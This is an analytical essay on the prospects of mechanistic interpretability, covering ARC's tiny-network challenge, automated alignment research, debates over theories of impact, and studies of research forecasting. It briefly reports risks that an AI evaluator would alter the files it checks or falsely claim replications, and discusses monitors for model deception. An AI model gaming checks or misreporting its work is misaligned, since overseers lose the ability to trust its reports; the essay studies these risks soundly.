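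### Full access, brains and a microprocessor

Many optimists point out that researchers can read every weight and activation in a neural network, change any of them, and repeat any experiment. Goodfire argues that this should make networks easier to understand than living things, which biologists have to study through imperfect measurements. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built themselves. He argues that AI researchers should be at least as ambitious as biologists, who aren't put off by the complexity of cells.

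In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether full access to a system's internals is enough to understand it. They used standard methods from neuroscience to study a simulated microprocessor, a chip used in early home computers, while it ran three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*. In one experiment they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Some transistors were essential to just one game because it depended on the basic operations they performed, such as part of an addition. A neuroscientist could mistake these for transistors specialized for that game. The methods found many patterns but didn't come close to explaining how the chip processes information.

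The chip study is good evidence that complete data does not automatically lead to understanding. But it is a weak argument for pessimism, because engineers understand the chip very well. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and memory, and those carry out instructions. The researchers failed to understand the chip because they used the wrong methods or looked at the wrong level.

A pessimist can reply that engineers understand the chip because other engineers designed it in separate parts with clear functions. People designed the training procedure for a neural network, but not the computation it produces, so Potts's remark that we built these systems ourselves gives less reason for optimism than it seems to. However, interpretability researchers now do more than disable parts. Nanda, for example, edited the Othello model's representation of the board, and the model then predicted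 the legal moves he expected. This is more like rewriting a value in the chip's memory than breaking a transistor.

Full access helps with every kind of success, since it makes hypotheses cheap to test. It doesn't provide the hypotheses.

### A network with 432 parameters

If full access to a network were enough to understand it, very small networks should be easy to understand. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI safety, published a hard test of this called *AlgZoo*. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that learned simple tasks. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed.

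Both networks read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. The smallest network that ARC discusses for this task has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to pick the smaller one. The researchers proved that the difference between its scores for the two positions is always

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend only on which of a few regions the pair of numbers falls in. In four of the regions, the relative sizes of a₀ and a₁ guarantee the right answer. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the network makes a mistake only when the numbers are nearly equal. The predicted error rate is 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

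ARC has an unusually exact definition of full understanding. It measures how much about the network remains surprising in bits, and learning something that had a 50% chance counts as one bit. Checking the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them took 14 bits. Comparing a₀ with a₁ in four regions added 4, and finding that they were almost equal in the other two added about 22, for a total of about 40. ARC thinks training plausibly applied that much selection to the network, in which case the explanation leaves nothing unexplained.

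Going region by region doesn't work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons approximately do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, for example, while others track what the largest would be if one recent number were left out. Using this idea, the researchers built by hand a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one, or use what they had learned to calculate the trained network's accuracy. Readers soon described more of the neurons, and one reader found a simple formula that closely fitted four of them, but they hadn't produced a complete explanation either.

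ARC challenges other researchers to estimate the network's accuracy from its structure as precisely as running it on random lists would with the same amount of computation. This is hard because each run takes only about 3,000 multiplications, and 10,000 runs would typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A person could understand a lot about how the network works and still produce a less precise estimate. ARC accepts that its own approach is ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not really "interpretability", because it wants algorithms that produce the estimates, whether or not people can follow them.

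So interpretability research could fail this test and still succeed at much else, including building a lie detector. But for the goal of fully understanding ordinary models, failure here is the most worrying evidence in the debate. A model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times larger than the network in this test. Language models can also easily do the same task, so a full explanation of one would presumably have to cover something similar. Researchers could instead train networks that are easier to explain, as Gao's team did, but that changes the goal from understanding existing models to replacing them.

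### Why networks might be more orderly than they look

An optimist can answer that large models are trained on data from a world full of regularities. A network that captures these regularities will usually predict better than one that memorises examples, so training should favour capturing them, and researchers may then recognise the same regularities inside the network. Goodfire's best example is Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from many species. Researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the model's activations. Other researchers found that language models arrange numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, which lets them add by rotating it.

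If different networks learn the same things, researchers don't have to start again with each new model. Induction heads are the standard example. According to Potts, their discovery also helped engineers design better state space models, an alternative to the usual architecture for language models. This and the many similar cases he lists support optimism about a science of deep learning and about new tools. He is much less positive about safety. In August 2025 he wrote that he still couldn't point to a success story there, and that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term while investing in interpretability for later.

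The similarities have limits. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes work in which networks with broadly the same architecture learned different mathematical procedures for the same task from the same data. In such cases, knowing one network's algorithm isn't enough to know another's. The researchers who studied Evo 2 also knew what to look for, and could tell when they had found it, because biologists already knew the tree of life. A concept that no person has had would be harder to recognise, and such concepts might matter most in a model much more capable than people.

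In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) support the field and argue that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. But they also argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true. Hendrycks and Hiscott make nearly the same point as a criticism, saying it is just an assumption that AI reasoning happens through processes people can grasp. Both sides agree that this is unproven but disagree about how likely it is.

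### Letting AI systems do the research

The arguments so far are based on a roughly fixed supply of researchers. If AI systems can do the research, it may not matter that explaining one circuit takes a person months. Interpretability looks well suited to automation because its experiments are entirely digital, and Goodfire reports promising results from its automated agents. But automation can rescue the field only if AI systems can do the work, people can tell good results from bad ones, and both happen before the models that most need explaining are in use.

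Evidence that AI systems can do alignment research has become fairly strong for problems with a clear score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI systems could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a language model, including deception and flattery. The systems proposed training methods and data to improve the model's results on several safety benchmarks at once without making it much less capable. Their best methods significantly reduced the bad behaviour. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the systems had not used, to longer conversations designed to audit the model, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the systems ideas from people at the start didn't improve the results.

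These were the strongest methods, so they don't show what a typical attempt would produce. More importantly for interpretability, the systems had to change a model's behaviour but not explain it. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks could already measure. Interpretability has no comparably trusted score for explanations, and an AI system optimising a flawed score may find explanations that exploit the flaws. Planted faults would be a better target because an auditor either finds the fault or doesn't, but someone would still have to make sure they resemble real ones.

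*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a system that evaluates interpretability research by running its code as well as reading the final report. The system receives the instructions, plans, code, data and results, and separate AI agents assess different aspects of the work. During development, the researchers saw a risk that the system would alter the files it was supposed to evaluate, so they restricted its access and tracked every change. They also worried that it would falsely report that it had replicated results, so they had another agent check its replications.

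Those precautions are sensible, and running the code is a much better test than asking whether a paper sounds convincing. But both problems show why people can't yet simply trust automated checking. Even if one AI system checks the research and another checks the first, people eventually have to rely on something they can verify themselves. This is hardest when an AI system is researching whether similar systems are deceptive.

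Checking also limits how much time automation can save. Suppose that a fifth of the work in a project is checking that only people can do, and that AI systems do the rest ten times faster. The project will take 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of its original time, so it will be about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI systems took no time at all, the project would be only five times faster. If the 3.6-fold speedup came two years before the models that people most need to understand, the field could do in those two years what would otherwise have taken about seven. That would be enough if the problem needed five more years of work at the old pace, but not if it needed 30.

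Goodfire agrees with Amodei that interpretability is in a race with model intelligence. But AI systems good enough to automate interpretability can probably also speed up the development of more capable AI, where progress is easier to measure. Automation could therefore make interpretability succeed much sooner but still leave it further behind model intelligence.

### How far a forecast should move

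An argument should change a forecast only if it would be less convincing in a world with the opposite outcome. The complexity theorem is true whether or not researchers will understand large models in 2035, so it should hardly change the estimate of someone who already knew the problem was difficult. Full access should also hardly change the estimate, because researchers have had it from the start, including the years in which they made little progress.

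The result on the 432-parameter network is more informative because it could have gone differently. Suppose that someone gives a 10% chance that researchers will fully understand a leading model by 2040. If they are going to succeed, there might have been a 60% chance that a network this small would still defeat them in early 2026. If they are going to fail, the chance might have been 90%. The forecast should then fall to

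(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.07

If ARC had succeeded, the same guesses would have raised the forecast to about 31%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a failure many people expected should lower a forecast only slightly, while a success would have raised it a lot. A general method that met ARC's challenge would be one of the best reasons for more optimism about full understanding.

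The technical arguments barely change the forecast for detection, because Amodei's goal of detecting most problems by 2027 doesn't require a short explanation, a unique circuit or a solution to an intractable problem. It depends on whether dangerous properties leave signals that carry over to new situations, and we can learn that only from experiments on particular models. Whether interpretability methods will beat baselines is also an empirical question, and the mixed record of sparse autoencoders is better evidence about it than any theorem.

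Automating interpretability research mostly makes forecasts with dates less certain. It might bring forward the full understanding of a model by decades, or produce many explanations that nobody has time to check. People who agree about every argument on compression, circuits and redundancy could still reasonably give very different probabilities of success by 2035 if they disagree about when AI systems will be able to do most of the research and whether anyone will be able to trust the results.

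## The argument that breakthroughs cannot be foreseen

Richard Ngo thinks people often can't say in advance what new science will be good for, although forecasts about interpretability assume they can. He first argued this in August 2023, in reply to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*. Segerie had gone through the proposed uses of the research and found most of them unconvincing. For example, he didn't understand how studying random circuits would help anyone catch a deceptive model.

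Ngo called this "the wrong type of reasoning to do about novel scientific research" because people can rarely picture what a major discovery will make possible until somebody has made it. Nobody could have described the applications of electricity before knowing what electricity was, and Galileo would have struggled to give a practical reason for studying astronomy. When another reader defended the essay, Ngo replied that much of it took the form "I don't see how", and that nobody sees how to do something until someone invents the technique.

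Ngo returned to the subject in December 2025, after Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained its move to pragmatic interpretability and put a lot of weight on theories of impact. He replied that this kind of reasoning steers people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He also made what he called a provocative version of the claim, that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of impact in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had come up with the theories.

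The argument has roughly this form:

1. Major discoveries often have uses that nobody could have described beforehand.
2. Interpretability research might lead to a major discovery.
3. So if someone can't see how the research would help, that is only weak evidence that it won't.

This supports the cautious conclusion that people should discount objections of the form "I don't see how this would help". In a later comment, Ngo leans toward the bolder conclusion that people shouldn't ask for a theory of impact at all. That needs the extra premise that asking does more harm than good, because a question can be worth asking even when a bad answer proves little.

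### What Galileo and Franklin said about usefulness

Galileo had little trouble justifying his work. In August 1609 he showed his telescope to the rulers of Venice and told them it would let them spot enemy ships at least two hours before the enemy could see theirs. They gave him his university post for life and nearly doubled his salary. A few months later he discovered four moons of Jupiter, and within a few years he was trying to sell the Spanish crown a way to use them for navigation. Jupiter's shadow hides each moon at the same instant for everyone on Earth. A navigator who knows the predicted time of an eclipse in Venice, for example, can compare it with his local time, and each hour of difference means 15 degrees of longitude. The method never worked well at sea, because it is hard to keep a telescope pointed at Jupiter from a moving ship, but mapmakers later used it successfully on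 land.

The early history of electricity fits Ngo's argument better. In 1749, after about two years of experiments, Benjamin Franklin wrote that he was a little chagrined to have produced "nothing in this way of use to mankind". But he proposed the lightning rod about a year later, and in 1753 an anonymous letter in the *Scots Magazine* described an electric telegraph with a separate wire for each letter of the alphabet, more than 80 years before anyone ran a commercial one.

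Newton and Darwin also had some idea of what their theories might lead to. Newton worked on the motion of the Moon, which sailors hoped to use for finding longitude. He also described a cannonball fired from a mountain fast enough to circle the Earth, though he meant to illustrate gravity, not to propose satellites. Darwin predicted that psychology would rest on a new foundation.

These scientists could usually name some uses for their research, but they missed most of the important ones. Franklin's lightning rod would not have helped anyone foresee the electric motor or the computer. These examples are enough to support the first premise if "uses" means the biggest uses. The bolder conclusion would require that people at the time could say nothing about what the research was good for, and the examples don't show that.

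### The failures that nobody remembers

Newton wrote about a million words on alchemy. He was as curious about it as he was about gravity, but almost nothing useful came of it. People who defend curiosity-driven research cite his work on gravity but rarely mention his alchemy, so their examples can't show how often such research produces something useful.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 curiosity-driven research programmes lead to a major breakthrough, and that for 40 of those 50, nobody could have described the main use in advance. Suppose also that nobody could describe a convincing use for 855 of the 950 programmes that fail.

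| | Breakthrough | No breakthrough | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No convincing use in advance | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| Convincing use in advance | 10 | 95 | 9.5% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how both sides can be partly right. Most breakthroughs (80%) had no use that anybody could describe beforehand, as Ngo says. Learning that a programme has no convincing use lowers its chance of success only from 5% to 4.5%, so the objection is weak. But programmes with a describable use succeed about twice as often as those without one, so someone choosing between programmes would still want to ask for a theory of impact.

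Segerie replied that Ngo's argument "proves too much", because if unforeseeable benefits are a reason to do interpretability research, they are a reason to do almost any research, including whatever a researcher would otherwise have worked on. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* had already dismissed the comparison with astronomy as too general. Segerie told Ngo that the only way to tell whether a direction is promising is to look at the particular agenda and list its main difficulties.

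This is a good objection to the argument as a positive case for interpretability, but Ngo also gave reasons to favor interpretability in particular. He called it the best bet for a theory of deep learning and cited superposition and induction heads as fundamental phenomena that it had uncovered. Another commenter doubted that it was the best bet, suggesting that researchers could work on a theory directly, for example by starting with the *neural tangent kernel*, a mathematical theory of very wide networks, and using interpretability to find out where it breaks down. Ngo answered that a grand theory has to connect neural networks to the world they learn about, which this sort of mathematics does little to explain. A third commenter added that existing theories had given no reason to expect the Othello model to keep track of the board.

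By this point, Ngo and his critics were arguing about whether interpretability research was likely to lead to a fundamental discovery, and whether another approach would get there faster. People can discuss those questions without knowing how the discovery will be used. A researcher who can't give a theory of impact should still be able to say what she hopes to find out and how she would know if she were wrong.

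### How specific does a plan have to be?

Dmitry Vaintrob, another AI safety researcher, makes a similar case in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*. He thinks that fundamental understanding of a system leads to unexpected kinds of tools. He also thinks the field is further along than the comparison with Galileo suggests, and likens it to physics in the early twentieth century, when physicists had many new ways to probe atoms but didn't know which of the regularities they found were fundamental.

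Vaintrob also describes one way the research could succeed, based on an idea from physics called scale separation. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking the vibrations of its atoms, because small-scale details affect the large-scale structure only through a few quantities such as heat and strain. Neural networks might also have levels that are mostly independent. Deception would belong to a high level, and perhaps only a couple of high-level behaviours would be active for each word a model writes. A monitor could then check every word with little computation, even if nobody understood the neurons underneath.

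Vaintrob doesn't claim that this will happen. He gives none of his stories more than a 50% chance of being true, and he thinks it entirely plausible that today's methods are on the wrong track. He only wants to refute the claim that interpretability is hopeless, which requires just one story with a reasonable chance of being true. Many research agendas could meet that low standard, and he concludes only that some fundamental interpretability research is needed.

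In *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, Vaintrob offers a useful compromise between demanding a full theory of impact and demanding nothing. He points out that there are many options between planning the whole solution to a logic game before starting and making random moves because they feel right. He was answering a writer who had spent several weeks looking for plans that covered all of AI safety and was unhappy to find no clear ones. Vaintrob thought the search was a mistake, since nobody is going to have a good plan from beginning to end.

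### What changed Segerie's mind

In a later review of *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, Segerie marked how likely each of his claims was to be right. He had become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and steering. Friends of his had tried something like autoencoders earlier without success, so he was surprised by how well they worked. He also thought he should have been more charitable about the indirect benefits of understanding models. He was now more sympathetic to exploratory work that might provide abilities "that we don't know about now", which is close to Ngo's argument.

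In 2023, Segerie also doubted that people could learn much new from a network's internals. He cited a study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, in which researchers looked only for concepts that an existing chess program used. Later that year, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, who got better at solving positions that involved those concepts. Segerie acknowledged the result but expects that future AI systems will be able to teach such things directly.

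These surprises support Ngo's argument less than they seem to. Other people had already proposed learning from a network's internals and separating overlapping features. Segerie knew about both ideas but underestimated how well they would work. His experience is a reason to distrust confident claims that a known plan will fail, rather than an example of a discovery with a use that nobody had thought of.

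He also kept most of his original priorities. He still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that outperformed ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic model, and he thought other work he had recommended, such as demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, had done more for safety.

### Does most progress come from breakthroughs?

Rohin Shah disagreed with Ngo's December 2025 comment for a different reason. Ngo had complained that AI safety researchers had become "marginalist", looking for modest improvements instead of trying to solve the fundamental problem. Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from marginal work, and argued that people who think such work can succeed should generally favour it.

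Ngo then distinguished two groups he had conflated. He said that some people in AI safety no longer try to make models more aligned and mostly produce evidence to persuade politicians or company leaders, while others do try, but through engineering rather than science. He wanted more "science-type" work, which could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance that a solution would work. Shah repeated his claim about progress, replacing "marginalist" with "engineering", and noted that Ngo's use of "engineering" includes much of what most people would call science.

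Even if Shah's claim is true, breakthroughs could account for most of the benefit. Imagine 990 successful incremental projects worth 1 unit each and 10 breakthroughs worth 200 each. Incremental work then accounts for 99% of the successes but only a third of the value (990 out of 2,990). To choose between the two kinds of project, a researcher also needs to know how often each fails. Suppose incremental projects almost always succeed. If one breakthrough attempt in 500 succeeds, the average attempt is worth 200/500 = 0.4 units, less than half as much as an incremental project. If one in 100 succeeds, the average attempt is worth 2 units, twice as much as an incremental project. Nobody knows which success rate is closer for interpretability.

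Nanda's team partly agrees with Ngo. They say that basic science might well have heavier tails, meaning that more of its value comes from a few extreme successes, and that ideally some of the field should work this way, though they disagree among themselves about how much. For exploratory projects, they recommend that researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then try to show that their findings help with a measurable task. Researchers can choose the task afterwards to suit what they found.

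This answers much of Ngo's complaint, because it requires a use after the discovery. Two weeks is very short for a fundamental theory, though the team allows longer when experiments are slow or there are signs of progress. The team describes Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic as unusually good at exploratory work. That group tends to start with an interesting question, try many things, and use measurable tasks mainly as a final check.

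Potts discusses a more general version of Shah's position, that engineering advances through concrete results and not through anything as vague as understanding. He allows that waiting to see may be reasonable, but says that if he held this view, he would want someone else to try the opposite.

A breakthrough could also do harm. One commenter replied to Ngo that curiosity was the main reason AI had advanced far enough to be dangerous. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand cognition, whereas deep learning researchers had put that aside to improve measurable performance. But he conceded that it is easy to find ways to read history as confirming one's theory. Segerie now thinks he exaggerated the danger that interpretability would speed up AI, but he still wouldn't be that surprised if it led to a new kind of AI that needs much less data.

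Ngo considers mechanistic interpretability one of roughly two parts of AI safety that seem robustly good. This is in some tension with his historical argument, because if nobody can foresee a discovery's most important uses, we can't be sure those uses will be good. He could reply that understanding things usually helps people control them, which is plausible, but then he would be relying on a general theory of impact after all.

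### Studies of where useful discoveries come from

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense studied whether its spending on research had paid off. In this study, Project Hindsight, investigators traced 20 weapons systems back to the advances that made them possible. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson reported in 1967 that the investigators had identified about 700 such advances and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Only two advances, or 0.3%, came from research with no practical aim.

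TRACES, a 1968 study for the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It looked at five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope. Of about 340 key events in their history, roughly 70% came from research with no particular application in mind, 20% from research with a practical mission and 10% from development.

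Much of the contradiction comes from how far back each team looked. Project Hindsight mostly went back about 20 years, whereas TRACES went back 50 years or more and found that undirected research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, so a 20-year limit would have missed much of it. The choice of cases also matters, since developing a missile may depend less on recent biology than developing a pill does. Each sponsor could also use its study's findings to defend its budget.

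In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps made the best-known case for basic research in medicine. They had specialists vote on the ten most important advances in treating heart and lung disease over the previous 30 years, and then identified 529 articles that had been essential to those advances. In 41% of the articles, the scientists had no clinical purpose when they did the work. Critics complained that the choice of articles depended too much on judgment. In 2003 Jonathan Grant and colleagues tried a more systematic method on advances in the care of newborn babies. They classed only between 2% and 21% of the underlying research as basic, depending on how they measured it. Their result shows how much the answer depends on the method, but it doesn't prove Comroe and Dripps wrong, because it comes from a different branch of medicine.

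Even a perfect study of this kind would have the same gap as the story about Newton, because it starts with successes and works backwards. Suppose undirected research supplied 70% of key events. If it received half of the money, it produced (0.7/0.5)/(0.3/0.5), or about 2.3 times as many key events per dollar as other research. If it received 85% of the money, it produced only about 0.4 times as many per dollar. Judging whether undirected research is a good bet therefore also requires counting the research that led nowhere.

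Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat avoided this problem in 2017 by starting with the grants. They followed about 365,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007, and checked whether patents had drawn on the results. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, while about 30% produced an article that a later patent cited. So other people did most of the patenting, often for purposes the original scientists may not have had in mind. Li, Azoulay and Sampat found no systematic relationship between how basic or applied a grant was and how likely a patent was to cite its results.

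This is the best of these studies, and it counts against both extremes. Research with an immediate practical aim was no more or less likely to be useful in this sense than research without one. However, a citation in a patent is a weak sign of usefulness, and many patents are worth nothing. Applicants to the NIH also have to persuade reviewers that their work matters, and the agency exists to improve health. Its "basic" grants are therefore closer to what Vaintrob recommends, which is research with a general reason to expect benefits but no detailed plan, than to curiosity without any theory of impact.

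### Robots in a maze

Ngo thinks people in AI alignment plan too much by *backchaining*, which means starting from the result they want and working back to what they should do now. He wants more *forward-chaining*, in which researchers start from what they can already study and follow whatever gives them useful feedback. He thinks most machine learning researchers have the opposite fault. People often cite an experiment by the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley in favour of exploring without a goal.

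They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In the ordinary version, the program tested a population of robots, scored each by how close it ended up to the exit, and bred the next generation from the best. In the other version, called *novelty search*, the score ignored the exit and measured how far a robot ended up from the places where other robots had finished:

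novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

where d₁ to dₖ are the distances to the k nearest finishing places. With k = 2, a robot that stops 3 units from one earlier finishing place and 5 units from another scores 4. A robot that stops where many others have stopped scores close to zero, even if it is right next to the exit on the wrong side of a wall.

The harder of the two mazes had a dead end close to the exit, and a robot had to move away from the exit to get around it. Rewarding closeness to the exit led the robots into the dead end, where any small change of route lowered their scores. This method solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs, no better than picking parents at random (4 of 40). Novelty search solved it in 39 of 40.

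However, the maze had an outer wall, which limited how many new places a robot could reach. When Lehman and Stanley opened a gap in the wall, robots could score well by wandering into empty space, and novelty search solved the maze in only about 5% of runs, hardly more often than selecting for closeness to the goal. Research is more like the open maze, because researchers can find any number of new facts about neural networks that nobody needs.

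The experiment is also weak evidence against theories of impact. The unsuccessful robots had no plan and were improving a misleading number one step at a time, much as Nanda thinks his team did when it spent months reducing the reconstruction error of autoencoders. A theory of impact is more like a rough map of the maze, which would show that the route to the exit first leads away from it. Lehman and Stanley also checked whether any robot had reached the exit, and without that check novelty search would have discarded the solution it produced.

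### Which kind of breakthrough could interpretability provide?

Some breakthroughs come from a surprising observation that nobody could have planned. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in late 1895, and doctors were using them to look at broken bones within a few months. The use was obvious once people saw a picture of the bones in a hand. Interpretability research has also produced surprises, such as the sudden formation of induction heads, but none has had such an obvious application. The discovery of a clear internal sign that a model is lying might have one.

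New instruments can take a long time to prove useful. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria through his microscope in the 1670s, but scientists didn't show convincingly that bacteria cause disease until nearly two centuries later. Interpretability researchers have built many instruments, including probes and autoencoders, and new instruments are probably the kind of breakthrough they are best placed to provide. Because their instruments are software, other people can try them on a new model within days. A better instrument could also come from outside the field. Dutch spectacle makers invented the telescope without trying to help astronomers, and Galileo then improved it.

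But better instruments don't guarantee understanding, as a former neuroscience student argued in reply to the hope that complete access to a network would make interpretability easier than brain science. The former student wrote that neuroscientists have collected increasingly detailed data for a hundred years, and many of them agree that the field still barely understands anything, mainly because it takes a theory to know which facts to collect.

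Ngo's examples of Newton and Darwin are about new theories, and theory is where interpretability has made the least progress. The field has useful working ideas, such as superposition, but nothing that lets researchers calculate in advance what a network will learn. A commenter on *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* thought that too few people were looking for new fundamental theories because most of the field was improving its current methods. If so, the possibility of a Newton-like breakthrough is a poor argument for most current interpretability research.

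Theories can also be slow to produce anything practical. James Clerk Maxwell published his equations for electromagnetic waves in 1865, Heinrich Hertz detected the waves in the late 1880s, and wireless telegraphy followed in the 1890s. Ngo objects to considering only plans that would work within ten years, which is a reasonable objection for science in general. But Segerie and Amodei both worry that dangerous AI could arrive sooner than that, and a theory that took 30 years to become useful would come too late. This is the objection to interpretability that Vaintrob takes most seriously. He expects that new theoretical ideas could come soon, but thinks extremely strange AI will very likely arrive before researchers have even rough ways to track deception by looking inside a model.

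## What studies show about predicting research

Ngo's argument is about the rare discoveries that change a field. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have tested how well people can predict more ordinary research. Forecasters' accuracy depends heavily on what they have to predict.

The result of one specified experiment is the easiest thing to predict, such as whether a sparse autoencoder or an ordinary probe will be better at detecting harmful requests in a particular set of conversations. It is harder to predict whether a project will succeed, because the researchers still have to work out many details and may run into problems. Forecasting a whole research agenda is harder still, because the forecast can take decades to check and the forecaster has to guess what ideas people will have later. Most disputes about interpretability are about agendas, but the best evidence on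 forecasting comes from predictions of single experiments.

### The result of one experiment

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, studied forecasts of how hard people would work at a tedious task. Nearly 10,000 online workers had ten minutes to score points by pressing two keys in turn, and different groups had different reasons to try hard. Some earned money for themselves, while others earned it for a charity. The researchers told 208 academics how three groups had done and asked them to predict the average scores of 15 others.

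The average of the academics' forecasts was close to the real results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Academics with more citations or a higher rank were no more accurate than the rest. As a group, the academics predicted the scores better than nonexperts did, but they were no better at ranking the 15 incentives. This is discouraging for anyone who wants experts to choose between research ideas, since that mostly requires ranking them.

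Averaging helps because individual mistakes partly cancel out, but it can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose that each forecaster's error has a shared part *b* and an independent random part with standard deviation *s*. The expected squared error of the average of *n* forecasts is then

b² + s²/n

If forecasters share an error of 5 points (b = 5) and their individual errors are typically 20 points (s = 20), a single forecaster is typically off by about 21 points and the average of 25 forecasters by only about 6. With b = 20 and s = 5, a single forecaster is still typically off by about 21 points, but averaging 25 forecasts only reduces the error to 20. The Google DeepMind researchers who expected autoencoders to beat probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks all knew the same argument for expecting this, so polling more of them might not have helped.

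Researchers have also asked people to predict whether a published finding will hold up when somebody repeats the study. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) set up markets on 44 psychology findings. Contracts paid out like Manifold's yes-or-no shares, but traders could exchange their winnings for money. Before trading, they also gave their own estimates in a survey. In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) combined the results with those of three similar projects, counting a forecast as correct if it was on the right side of 50%.

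| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market correct | Survey correct | Always guessing the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology papers from 2008 | 40 | 37.5% | 70% | 58% | 62.5% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, with many laboratories per finding | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
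| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

The last column, calculated from the replication rates, shows how much the forecasters added. In economics they added nothing. In the first psychology project, predicting that every finding would fail would have been more accurate than the survey, though nobody knew beforehand that most would fail. Over all four projects combined, the markets did much better than guessing, but they overestimated the replication rate. Their average price implied a rate of 63%, and the actual rate was 49%.

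Predicting a replication is easier than predicting most new research, because someone has already run the experiment. Forecasters can look at the size of the original study and the strength of its evidence. Gordon and colleagues found that the original study's p-value, a measure of how surprising its result would be if there were no real effect, was related to whether the finding replicated.

More recent results are similar for people but worse for machines. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* describes SCORE, a programme that tested claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Two methods of collecting human forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time, each measured by its most favourable metric. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested automated systems for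 the same programme, including artificial prediction markets. These reproduced the spread of human judgments modestly well but couldn't distinguish claims that would replicate from claims that wouldn't.

An open competition had slightly better results. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, ten teams made automated forecasts about 132 claims in the first round, and none beat the Brier score of 0.25 from always answering 50%. In the second round, each of 15 teams had at least one model that beat 0.25. The teams may have learned from the first round, but picking each team's best model after seeing the results exaggerates the improvement.

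### Language models that predict results

Language models have done much better on other tests. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), introduced BrainBench, which pairs summaries of recent neuroscience papers with versions that have the same background and method but different results. The test-taker has to pick the real one. Language models averaged about 81%, while neuroscientists averaged about 63%.

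The models did not have to explain their choices. The researchers measured how surprising each version was to the model, using a quantity called *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words or word fragments, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th one after seeing those before it. A model that gave each of these a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's answer.

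BrainBench is an unusual test of forecasting, because the model is shown the real result and only has to recognise it. In a later paper, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on scientific text written backwards also did well on the test. Models can therefore succeed without reasoning from method to result in the order a human expert would. They might have learned something real about neuroscience, but they might also be noticing small mismatches between a false result and the rest of the summary.

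Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a harder test that is closer to what interpretability researchers need. They described pairs of competing methods from AI papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot, without the results. The forecaster had to predict which method would win on more of the paper's benchmarks. The test set had 1,585 pairs, and at least one method in each pair was newer than the training data of GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model they used.

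GPT-4.1 got about 52% right before special training, even with a tool that found and summarised relevant older papers. After training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, it got 77% right. Training it to write out its reasoning first didn't help, probably because the reasoning it learned from was poor.

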